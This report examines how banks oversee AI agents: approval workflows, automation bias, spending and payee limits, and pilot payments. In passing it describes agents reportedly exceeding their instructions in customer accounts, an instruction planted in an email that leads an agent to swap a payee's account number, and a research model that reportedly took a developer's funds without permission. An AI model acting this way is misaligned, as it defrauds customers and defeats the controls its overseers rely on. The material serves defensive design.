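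The banks' main objection is to shared passwords. The National Law Review explains that an agent that logs in as the customer has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail. A bank's own agent has the same weakness when it works under a clerk's login. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, also said that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent, and asked who would be liable for a mistake. He put the number of blocked attempts by major agents at only ten to twenty a week.

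The restrictions were largely precautionary. On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents operating inside customers' accounts, and that some had apparently gone beyond their instructions. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

Wells Fargo dealt with the danger by contract. Under the new terms described in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may block particular tools. It already had similar rules for people. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, customers could give another person "View Only" or "View and Transact" access, which is close to the difference between an observer and an executor. Customers were responsible even for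 transactions by a delegate that the customer "did not want or intend". The bank's summary of the November terms does not mention a view-only setting for AI agents.

Other banks have since combined the two approaches. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, which bars outside agents, changed its terms in November to make customers responsible for what such agents do. Federal law protects consumers against certain unauthorised electronic transfers, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes, so the terms may not settle every dispute.

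Read-only access protects the customer's money better than their privacy. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Muse can read balances, transactions and mortgage details through Plaid. Muse also browses the web and sends emails, so it appears to meet all three of Willison's conditions. JPMorgan can stop it from making a payment but cannot control what it does with the data afterwards.

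Critics suspect the banks are also protecting cheap deposits. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move the money to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers reports that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined earnings. In Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?*, a writer with 40 years in banking argues that "protecting customers and protecting cheap funding are different objectives" and that banks should be honest about the difference.

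Bill Pan (2026) reports in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* that Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear of such an exodus "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly. But customers have to compare rates and remember to switch, and an agent would do that for them.

The security case for refusing shared passwords is strong whatever the effect on deposits, but it is not a reason to stop an agent from proposing a transfer for the customer to approve. According to Hong, the German bank Scalable Capital lets ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades that the user has approved, but not make payments or withdrawals. JPMorgan has set no timeline for letting outside agents act on accounts. It is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more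 interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank can limit and monitor Smart Cash in ways it cannot with Muse, but customers may fairly ask whether Smart Cash will ever move their money to a competitor.

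## Recommenders, whose proposals a person must approve

When a recommender makes a mistake, the bank relies on a person to notice it and on software that does exactly what that person approved.

### One proposal, from draft to payment

Suppose a customer tries to pay a builder £6,200, and the other bank rejects the payment because one digit of the account number is wrong. The recommender at the payment-exceptions desk reads the original instruction, the rejection message and the customer's email giving a new number. It drafts a replacement payment with a short explanation and files both in the desk's queue.

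The draft is a form with fixed fields for the amount, the payee, the account numbers and the payment date. Once the agent has filed it, the bank's software locks the form so the agent can't change it. Later that morning a payments clerk opens the case under her own login. If she approves it, a separate program makes the payment from the locked form. If she rejects it, she records why, and the case goes to a colleague or back to the agent. She can also edit it, but if she changes the account number she has in effect prepared a new payment, so separation of duties requires a colleague to approve it.

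The approval has to apply only to that form. If the system recorded only that the clerk had approved the case, and the agent could still edit the draft, an instruction planted in a later email might make it swap the account number. The money would then go to a fraudster with her name on the approval. The approval also has to expire. The customer may give up waiting and pay the builder by card on Tuesday, so an approval from Monday should not still release the money on Wednesday. Finally, each approval has to work only once, because the software could otherwise make a second payment when it retries after a failed connection.

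Software can prevent all of this with a fingerprint of the form, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit. The approval stores the fingerprint, the clerk's identity and an expiry time. Just before paying, the payment program recomputes the fingerprint, checks that it matches the stored one and that the approval has not expired, and marks the approval as used. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper from IBM's consultancy Promontory, which serves regulated firms, recommends logging the exact parameters and time of every tool call. An auditor can use such a log to compare what the clerk approved with what the bank did.

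The clerk needs to see the actual payment the program will make, because the agent's description could be wrong or manipulated. "Corrected payment to the customer's builder" would read the same if the account belonged to a thief. The most important fact here is that the new account number came from an email, which anyone could have sent. If the screen shows the source of each field and highlights the changed digits, she will know to ring the customer on the phone number the bank already holds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a reviewer should be able to see the system's confidence, reasons and limits when making the decision.

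A full record of what the agent did is of limited use to a reviewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who checked a step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. A new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a worry for banks, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ring the customer to check.

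### What banks use recommenders for

Deutsche Bank uses agents to assess its suppliers' controls. According to the bank's *From tools to agents* (2026), one agent retrieves the relevant control questions, another analyses the documents the supplier has sent and a third proposes an outcome. Trained assessors review, edit or override the proposals before any decision is final.

Minfin's *Deutsche Bank запустив AI-агента, який перевіряє походження статків клієнта* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Deutsche Bank announced an agent that investigates where wealthy clients' money came from. The agent searches client files and approved outside sources, points out gaps and inconsistencies, and drafts a preliminary assessment for an employee to check. The bank expects the technology to help it take on 30% more new clients in its emerging-markets segment in 2026 than in 2025. Unless the bank adds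 staff, each employee will have more assessments to check.

Neither of these tasks moves money, but approving a bad proposal can still be expensive. The bank may end up with a supplier that loses its data or a client whose wealth came from crime, and it may not find out for years. A clerk who sends £6,200 to the wrong account will probably hear about it within days and be more careful next time. The assessors get much less of this feedback.

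McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, an interview with Deutsche Bank's Marcus Chromik, describes agents that help draft analyses so that credit officers can focus on cases where their judgement matters. The bank's technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, said in October 2026 that AI had cut some decisions on loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes. CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* does not specify whether a person approves each of those loans, but any such review would have to be brief.

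Banks also commonly use agents in money-laundering investigations, where the agents collect the evidence and write a recommendation, and an investigator decides. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports that McKinsey has seen banks cut the human time spent on these cases by more than 40%, and that the agents' reports were more complete than the analysts' when scored against a checklist. A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts such reports for investigators to rework and is designed to avoid an "approve-and-go" process.

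Reviewing an agent's work after it acts protects the bank less than approving its proposals first. WindPress' *Banking on change* reports that the US bank BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", each with a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Managers usually review a junior's work after it is done. If a digital employee can send a payment before its supervisor looks, it is an executor, and the supervisor can only catch a mistake after the payment has gone out.

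The same distinction matters when a bank decides which actions need approval. McKinsey divides tasks by risk, according to a summary by the news site Infobae in October 2026. Credit decisions, the resolution of fraud cases and the granting of privileged access (logins with unusually wide powers) need a person's authorisation first. For medium-risk tasks, staff can review samples chosen by documented criteria. Low-risk automation can run under continuous monitoring, with people handling only the exceptions. This division is reasonable, but when staff review a sample of an agent's actions, the agent is a recommender only if every action waits for that review. If the actions go ahead at once, the agent has execution rights and needs an executor's limits.

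### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it causes, which are following bad advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. A clerk might approve a payment to the wrong account because the agent proposed it, or overlook a second failed payment because the agent did not mention it.

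*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles the approval step. The agent sometimes tried to do more than its task required, and participants who had to approve its actions one by one allowed 96 of 238 such attempts, or 40%. Among the first 94 participants, permission rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than case-by-case approval did. A trained clerk who is accountable for the money would probably block more than 60%, but a bank would be unwise to assume that she catches nearly everything.

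The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. On many approval screens, approving takes one click, while rejecting means choosing a reason and writing a note, so a tired clerk may let a doubtful case through.

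The laboratory figures on automation bias may be too pessimistic for bank staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

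Field studies in lending are the best evidence for banks, although they concern scoring models rather than agents. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had evaluators assess loan applications together with an algorithm, varying how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a real mistake. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

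Showing people the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it helped them choose when to disagree. People were most useful when the reasons seemed to contradict each other, and they saved good borrowers from rejection without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found something similar at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators made the best decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

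The largest of these studies, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. It examined 18,490 loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the AI's terms.

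The officers' decisions earned an average of CNY 13,153 per loan, 9% more than the CNY 12,109 for the AI's, but the officers also lent more per loan. As a share of the amount lent, the average gain was only about 0.2%, and the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans. The estimated gain assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, which nobody can check.

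The differences between officers' good and bad decisions are probably more reliable than the average. Officers added more when they used facts the model did not have, such as whether the borrower's family would help. They added less at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers attributed to fatigue, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. An approval step seems to work best when the reviewer has information the model lacks and time to use it.

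Evidence from fraud and money-laundering teams is thinner. Zhang and colleagues reported that OCBC's analysts found money-mule alerts easier to work through with written explanations, but the analysts may have understood the cases faster or thought about them less. A test with deliberately wrong explanations would help show which.

### The arithmetic of reviewing everything

Suppose a desk's recommender makes 1,000 proposals a day and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the 20 wrong ones, so they stop 14 and approve 6. At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours. If a reviewer has six productive hours in a shift, the desk needs nine people, each checking about 111 proposals a day to find one or two that are wrong.

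At £30 an hour the reviews cost £1,500 a day, or about £107 for each mistake caught. With the same team and catch rate, that would be far too much to spend on checking £15 fee refunds but well worth it for £6,200 payments that the bank may never recover.

Three minutes is also optimistic for a complicated proposal. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses 20 minutes per alert in its illustrative staffing estimates, and at that pace the 1,000 proposals would take 333 hours and 56 people. In its most extreme scenario, a rule-based system produces about 533,000 alerts a day. No team could review that many, so analysts would have to pick cases arbitrarily, and their choices would be biased.

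The catch rate is the least certain number in the example, since most banks have no way of knowing it. If reviewers caught only 60% of wrong actions, 8 would go through each day. A better agent might lower the catch rate further, because reviewers would rarely see a mistake. If 0.2% of proposals were wrong, there would be 2 mistakes a day, and each of the nine reviewers would see one roughly every four or five days. The reviews would still take 50 hours. Even if boredom cut the catch rate to 30%, only one or two wrong actions a day would go through, fewer than the original 6. But reviewers who have stopped reading would also miss a fraudster's planted instruction, which may cause a far larger loss than an ordinary mistake.

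### When approval becomes routine signing

Sceptics argue that this boredom is the normal outcome. IBM Promontory warns that when an agent is right 99% of the time, reviewers' checks become superficial and the bank has a "human-in-name-only". The reviewer usually sees only the end of a long chain of steps, after the agent's early choices have ruled out most of the alternatives. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out". In a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer. The survey did not measure how often the bias occurs.

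If the sceptics are right, approval can do harm. Managers may give the agent riskier work because they believe somebody is checking it, and the clerk takes the blame when something goes wrong. Checking can also take so long that the bank might as well have done the work the old way. Hall gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying.

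The most promising reply is to give reviewers fewer but harder cases. IBM Promontory suggests sending a case to a person when the agent's confidence is low, its proposal conflicts with policy or its behaviour departs from the usual pattern. A bank could also consider the size of the payment and whether it can get the money back. Suppose these rules flag 200 of the 1,000 proposals, and those 200 contain 15 of the 20 mistakes. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged proposal and catch 85% of those mistakes. The other 800 go ahead without approval, and staff check 40 of them afterwards.

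| | Approve all 1,000 | Approve the riskiest 200, check 40 others |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 50 hours | About 35 hours |
| Mistakes stopped in time | 14 | About 13 |
| Mistakes that go through | 6 | About 7 |
| Of those, among the riskiest 200 | 4 or 5 | About 2 |

Slightly more mistakes get through, but fewer dangerous ones, and the reviewers save 15 hours. This result depends on the rules picking the right cases. An agent can be confidently wrong, and a fraudster who knows that the bank reviews payments above £1,000 will ask for £950. The bank also has to accept that its agent is now an executor for the other 800 cases.

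The random sample of 40 is meant to catch mistakes the rules miss but, like a small sample of an observer's unflagged cases, it will usually contain none. If there are 5 mistakes among the 800 cases, the chance of finding any is only 22% a day. The sample is better at detecting a large rise in the error rate. If an update to the model raised the rate to 5%, the first day's sample would have an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. IBM Promontory also expects random checks to keep the staff who supervise agents alert, since any of their cases might be checked.

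A bank that does not know what share of errors its reviewers catch can plant some to find out. Leigh Coney, a consultant cited in the same American Banker article, recommends putting deliberate mistakes into the agent's output, tracking who notices them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. If a bank planted ten a day for 20 working days and reviewers caught 140 of the 200, it could estimate the catch rate at 70%, give or take about 6 points. The planted mistakes have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high. The payment program also has to recognise them and refuse to pay, even if the clerk approves them.

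Requiring reasons can also help, but the bank should ask for them on both approvals and rejections, so that approving isn't less work. IBM Promontory would replace the approve and reject buttons with questions, such as which assumptions drove the agent's choice, but a reviewer could answer many of these by copying from the agent's explanation. *Trusting the Tool* points to a stronger method, which is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. At the payments desk, the clerk could look up the builder's account number and type it in, and the software would compare it with the agent's. This takes longer, so it suits the 200 hard cases better than all 1,000.

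An agent's explanations don't always help. They helped the loan evaluators, but *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. This is another reason to link every claim to its evidence, as in an observer's reports. People may also avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised non-White or female borrowers.

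Pay and targets therefore affect the quality of review. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise says that a reviewer's career should not suffer if overriding the system slows the work down. Better incentives do not solve everything, however. Chen and colleagues found that after the Chinese lender began to count loan quality in its officers' evaluations in July 2024, officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more harm.

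Limiting each reviewer's load addresses fatigue directly. The Chinese officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, about three a working day, and OCBC's three analysts shared 302 alerts in a month, about five each a working day. A payments clerk reviewing 111 proposals a day has simpler cases but far less time to notice anything odd. A bank can cap the number of cases per shift, and Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams. When the queue exceeds the cap, the safe rule is to let unreviewed proposals expire, even though customers will then wait longer and complain. Managers will be tempted to approve overdue cases automatically or hand them to a second agent, which may miss the same problems as the first. If the queue is too long every day, the bank should hire more reviewers or have the agent make fewer proposals.

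## Executors, which act within fixed limits

A bank can also shorten the approval queue by letting an agent carry out some actions without asking anyone. The agent is then an executor, and its limits have to replace the reviewer's check. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, as it does an observer's read-only access.

### What each limit stops and what it lets through

The narrowest executor has a short list of allowed actions. An agent whose only tool posts refunds cannot open accounts or change a customer's address, whatever a fraudster persuades it to attempt. The list should also leave out any tool that would let the agent widen its own limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to giving agents payment cards, explains how a business can cap the spending on each card and how it can let an agent create cards and cardholders. A cap on each card does little to limit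 an agent that can create more cards.

A list of permitted actions does not control where the money goes, so the bank also limits whom the agent can pay. In Stripe's example, a travel-booking agent can pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants or shops. A list of named accounts is stricter than a list of business types, because a criminal could own a business of an approved type. Even named accounts offer little protection if someone can change the list. Fraudsters often pose as a supplier with new bank details, and if a clerk updates the list to match, the agent will pay the fraudster.

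A cap per transaction limits the cost of one mistake, and daily caps on the number and total value of transactions limit how often the agent can repeat it. Stripe's sample settings allow $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month, so a faulty agent could make ten $100 purchases before the card stopped working.

Such caps can be looser than they appear. If a daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend two days' allowance within a few minutes, so a rolling 24-hour window is safer. The cap may also apply to the amount approved at purchase rather than to the final charge. In Stripe's example, a $75 payment is approved and the seller later collects $92.

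A time limit can end a task after, say, five minutes, which stops an agent that keeps repeating the same step. It can also restrict the agent to hours when staff are on duty, so that a fault on Sunday does not go unseen until Monday. Neither limit slows the agent down, though, so at one payment a second it could still make 300 payments in five minutes.

A ring-fenced account holds only the money the agent may use. eWeek's *Robinhood Now Lets AI Agents Trade Stocks, Spend Money* describes one example, Robinhood's separate accounts for customers' agents. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agents can place only "long equities orders", which means buying shares and selling shares the account already holds. A share price cannot fall below zero, so if the account cannot borrow, the customer can lose everything in it but no more. That cap no longer holds if somebody keeps refilling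 the account, as London did while Leeson was losing money in Singapore.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a single-use credential, a card number that works for one payment. The agent asks to spend a specific sum at a specific shop, and receives the number if the customer approves within 30 minutes. If the price rises at the checkout, the customer has to approve the new total. A thief who later finds the number in the agent's records cannot use it. The agent may still choose a bad product, and it can request another card a minute later, so Stripe's wallet can also cap spending per transaction, per day and over 30 days.

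With delayed release, the bank's software accepts a payment from the agent but holds it for, say, two hours, so that staff or the customer can cancel it. Unlike a payment that needs approval, it goes out if nobody acts, so the delay helps most when the bank also alerts someone with a reason to check, such as the customer. Delayed release doesn't work for a customer who needs to pay immediately, and a fraudster can schedule a payment for the middle of the night, when the customer may not see an alert in time.

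A bank can also restrict an agent to actions that staff can undo, such as moving money between a customer's own accounts. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025) reports that banks and payment companies have put agents into handling exceptions, matching invoices, supporting collections and sorting disputes, where errors are "visible and reversible". Errors need to be visible as well as reversible because staff can't correct a wrong ledger entry until they find it, and the time to undo a payment is often limited. Stripe, for example, gives a business 110 days to dispute a card charge.

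An executor can stay within these limits and still do the wrong thing. An opinion piece from Garanti BBVA's Romanian bank in BankingNews argues that a customer's mandate to an agent should fix the permitted operations, amounts, payees and period of validity. It adds that an agent can respect all of these terms, and the bank can process the payment correctly, even though the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep €5,000 in a current account and move the rest to wherever it earns more. The agent might lock up money the customer needs for next month's tax bill without breaking any rule.

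### A refund agent's limits

Suppose a bank gives a refund agent four limits. The agent may refund at most €200 at a time, make at most 50 refunds a day, pay out at most €5,000 a day in total, and send money only to the account it came from.

Fifty refunds of €200 would come to €10,000, twice the daily total, so the agent can never use both allowances in full. If every refund is for the same sum of a euros, where a is no more than 200, the number it can make in a day is

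N = min(50, 5,000 ÷ a), rounded down

If refunds average €100, the agent reaches its limits on the number and total value of refunds at the same time. If the average is lower, it reaches the number limit first, and if it is higher, it reaches the value limit first.

| Case | Refunds requested | What the agent can pay | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small refunds | 400 customers, €12 each | 50 refunds, €600 | 50 refunds a day |
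| A few large refunds | 30 customers, €200 each | 25 refunds, €5,000 | €5,000 a day |
| A new payee | One customer, €80 to a different account | Nothing | Only to the account the money came from |

In the first case, a software fault has charged 400 customers a €12 fee twice. The refunds come to €4,800, which is within the limit on the daily total, but the agent can make only 50 refunds a day, so it would need eight days to finish. Staff could instead correct all 400 accounts at once with an ordinary program. The cap on the number of refunds is inconvenient here, but it also stops a faulty agent early. An agent that posted one wrong refund every ten seconds would reach the cap in a little over eight minutes.

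In the second case, the agent pays 25 customers and passes the other five to a person. The agent can lose at most €5,000 a day with or without the €200 cap per refund, but the cap means a thief needs at least 25 refunds to take the full amount, which gives staff more chances to notice.

In the third case, the customer has closed the old account and wants the €80 in a new one. The request is honest, but a fraudster would write the same message, so a person has to check it whatever the amount.

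The payee rule does not stop a dishonest customer from paying for a service from their own account, using it and then talking the agent into a refund. The four limits also do not compare a refund with the original payment, so the agent could refund €200 on a €3 fee, or refund the same fee twice. The bank should make the refund tool require a reference to the original payment and refuse to return more than the customer paid. It should also apply the €200 cap to the total refunded on each payment, so that the agent cannot split a €600 refund into three. With these checks, one agent can still lose up to €5,000 a day, and a fault that lasts longer or affects several copies of the agent can cost more.

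### Payments made as demonstrations

Several of the best-known agent payments were single transactions to test a system. On 2 March 2026 Santander (2026) announced that it and Mastercard had completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated bank's systems. The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent bought a T-shirt in Spain. The payment went through the bank's live infrastructure in a controlled environment, and Santander said it was not a commercial launch. The agent acted within "predefined limits and permissions", but Santander's announcement does not give the amounts or identify who, if anyone, approved the purchase. The test therefore shows that the bank's systems can process an agent's payment, but it reveals little about how much freedom the agent had.

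Two days later, Mastercard (2026) announced a similar transaction in Singapore with the banks DBS and UOB, in which an agent booked a ride to Changi Airport.

The customer's approval is much clearer in ING's payment, which was announced in June and which the companies involved described as a European first. According to Mastercard (2026), an ING customer in the Netherlands wanted a wedding anniversary gift. The merchant's agent found concert tickets within the customer's budget, offered a selection and completed the purchase only after the customer explicitly approved it. The transaction was labelled as involving an agent, and ING authenticated the customer and authorised the payment. The agent belonged to the merchant and had no power over the ING account. From the customer's side, it was a recommender.

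ING used the same arrangement in a pilot with Visa in Germany. The Paypers' *Worldline, ING and Visa complete live agentic payment pilot* reports that the customer told a merchant's agent what to buy and when. The agent found a product, the customer confirmed the purchase with a passkey and a biometric check, and ING authorised the payment.

In November 2026 JPMorgan and the South Korean company Hyundai Card ran a test with much larger sums but no real money. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* (2026) describes a simulated company whose Frankfurt subsidiary had to keep at least €4.5 million in its account. When the balance fell below that, Hyundai Card's agent asked three banks, two of them simulated, for a price. It chose the best offer and arranged to buy up to €800,000 with pounds from the London subsidiary. JPMorgan's agent checked the identity and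 authority of Hyundai Card's agent before carrying out the deal.

Singh reports in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* that deals within the limits went through automatically, while the system rejected others or referred them to a person. It blocked one deal that would have taken the balance in pounds below its minimum. The limits worked in a scenario the companies had planned. But Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit, built the two agents and the controls, so the test did not show how the system would handle an outside party's agent or a hostile one.

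The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that BNY and Microsoft tested a negotiation between their AI agents over the price of US Treasury securities. Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent a description of an acceptable deal, and BNY had fixed what the agents could do and whom they could deal with. People approved the trade after the agents agreed on a price, so here too the agents proposed a trade but did not execute it.

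### Agents in daily use

Most agents in daily use at banks can take only minor actions, or work just before or just after a person's decision. Capital One's Chat Concierge, which helps car buyers, can book appointments. Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One’s AI stairway to heaven* describes this choice of low-stakes actions as deliberate and reports that the bank is in no hurry to use agents for credit decisions. The British bank Starling already lets its assistant create Spaces, which are separate savings pots within an account. The assistant will also prepare payments to other people, which the customer will authorise with a tap. Starling plans to offer this to all retail customers by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026).

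Some agents close customers' cases without staff. At the Nordic bank Lunar, 80% of customer sessions end without a person stepping in, its technology chief said in Realtid's *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*. He also said the AI may not act by itself at critical points. Staff look at money-laundering cases, and customers have to approve larger payments, for example with the BankID app. Many of the 80% may be simple questions that required no action.

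Klarna, the Swedish payments company and bank, offers the closest parallel to the refund agent. Its 2024 launch announcement in FF News listed refunds, returns, disputes and wrong invoices among the queries its assistant handled. CXM (2025) reports that by November 2025 Klarna's chief executive was comparing the assistant's output to the work of 853 full-time staff and estimating savings of about $60 million. The launch announcement did not give a limit per refund or explain when a person has to approve one. Klarna is therefore an example of an agent dealing with refunds in live use, but not clear evidence of an agent paying them unattended.

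BNY's payment-repair agent has one narrow task. According to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, it reads the address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out, for example, which country a "York" is in. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review, which makes it a recommender, although BNY calls it a digital employee. Checks that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open investigations in payments have fallen by nearly 80%.

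BNY also uses digital employees for reconciliation, which means matching the bank's records against each other or against another institution's. In its account, Microsoft does not specify whether they can post corrections to the ledger. In Anand and Bautzer's *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*, BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, describes an agent nicknamed "Payment Pete" that has its own login and can act in the bank's systems. Whether it could release a payment depends on that login's permissions.

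UBS comes closer to real execution. Anand and Bautzer report that after a financial adviser and a client have decided on a transaction, agents can place the trades and complete the transfers. A person makes the decision, but the agent can still misread it and, for instance, sell the wrong fund. The adviser's approval should therefore apply to the exact order, as at the payment-exceptions desk.

Closing sanctions alerts is a different kind of execution, because it moves no money but ends the bank's investigation. RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* describes a proof of concept that the software vendor SymphonyAI ran with one client. The agents cleared alerts that turned out to concern someone other than the sanctioned party. When they could not find enough evidence, they sent the case to a person with their reasons. The 90% measures the work saved, and a bank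 would also need to know how many real matches the agents cleared by mistake.

Some reports make execution sound more common than these cases suggest. PYMNTS's *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement* claimed in February 2026 that agents were already moving money in compliance, cash management and payment routing, but named no bank that let them do so. It also noted that most finance leaders still required a person to check material accounting entries and capital allocation decisions.

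### Whether an agent should pay without approval

Banks have let ordinary software make payments unattended for decades. A standing order, for example, pays out every month without new approval. Supporters of unattended agents want to extend this to payments that need some interpretation, because human approval is slow, costs money and catches only some errors. An agent can also work while staff are asleep, which iProUP lists as an advantage of JPMorgan's system.

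The four executives in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* expect software to take over routine approvals, while staff handle large, unfamiliar or contradictory cases. They also accept that a company remains answerable for a payment after it removes the human approver. All four work for companies that sell payment or automation technology. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, takes a similar but more cautious view. He forecasts that, for now, agents will most plausibly execute within tight constraints as part of a process that people control, but his exploratory study of market data does not test this.

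American Express backs unattended purchases with a promise to cover erroneous ones made by agents registered on its network. This gives the company a good reason to keep such errors rare. Fortune (2026) reports that it expects agents to improve and customers' confidence to bring more transactions. It also expects fewer disputes, because it gives payment credentials only to verified agents and authenticates the cardholder first.

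Under JPMorgan's terms for January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Black Enterprise reports that Chase has warned customers that authorised transactions may not be reversible.

Opponents reply that limits do not settle who is responsible, a question Bank of America was still working on when it asked for a person to approve money leaving an account. Treasury Today (2026) reports that JPMorgan's payments division has published a case study of accountability problems that arise even when agents stay within approved parameters. The rules for disputed card payments are another difficulty, because they assume that a person chose to buy something. In The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* (2026), a company that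 sells dispute-management software warns that nobody has adapted the rules to agents that buy under a general permission given earlier. The company has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the gap is real. For example, a customer who asked for running shoes and received the wrong pair authorised the agent but never chose that pair.

A spending limit also works only if the agent cannot reach other money. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told CNBC, as quoted in CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, that the agent "will never be able to do anything out of the box" a company draws around it. The same article reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, to pay a fee, a research model had taken funds from a developer's wallet without permission. The coins were on a test network and had no real value, but a spending cap on the model's own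 wallet would not have prevented this, because the money belonged to someone else. Toh's promise therefore depends on the agent's credentials as much as on its spending limit.

Many customers are also unwilling to let agents act freely. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* reports that 47% of chief financial officers would give agents no access to treasury management, the handling of a company's cash and investments, and only 32% showed high interest in using them for it. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. These attitudes may change as agents become familiar, but a bank that ignores customers' wishes will get complaints even about payments that were technically correct.

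The two sides disagree more about payments to strangers than about refunds, which a bank has a fair chance of reversing. For refunds, an executor with low daily caps and staff who check its work the next morning seems reasonable. A payment to a new payee is what a fraudster would ask for, so it is worth a few minutes of a person's time to check. In the published tests that involved real payments and named an approver, a person confirmed the deal. None of these banks has published the error rate of agents that pay unattended, so outsiders cannot compare it with that of staff.

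## Checking each action outside the model

An executor's limits work only if a program applies them to every action the agent proposes. This program, the action check, sits between the model and the bank's systems and allows each action, refuses it or escalates it to a person.

A bank can enforce an agent's role outside the model, for example by having the refund tool, or a program in front of it, reject anything over €200 whatever the model writes. It is easier to write the limit into the agent's instructions, such as "refund no more than €200, and only to the account that paid", but the refund tool doesn't receive those instructions. The model will usually respect the limit, but if it misreads the instructions or follows a planted one instead, the tool will still pay €900.

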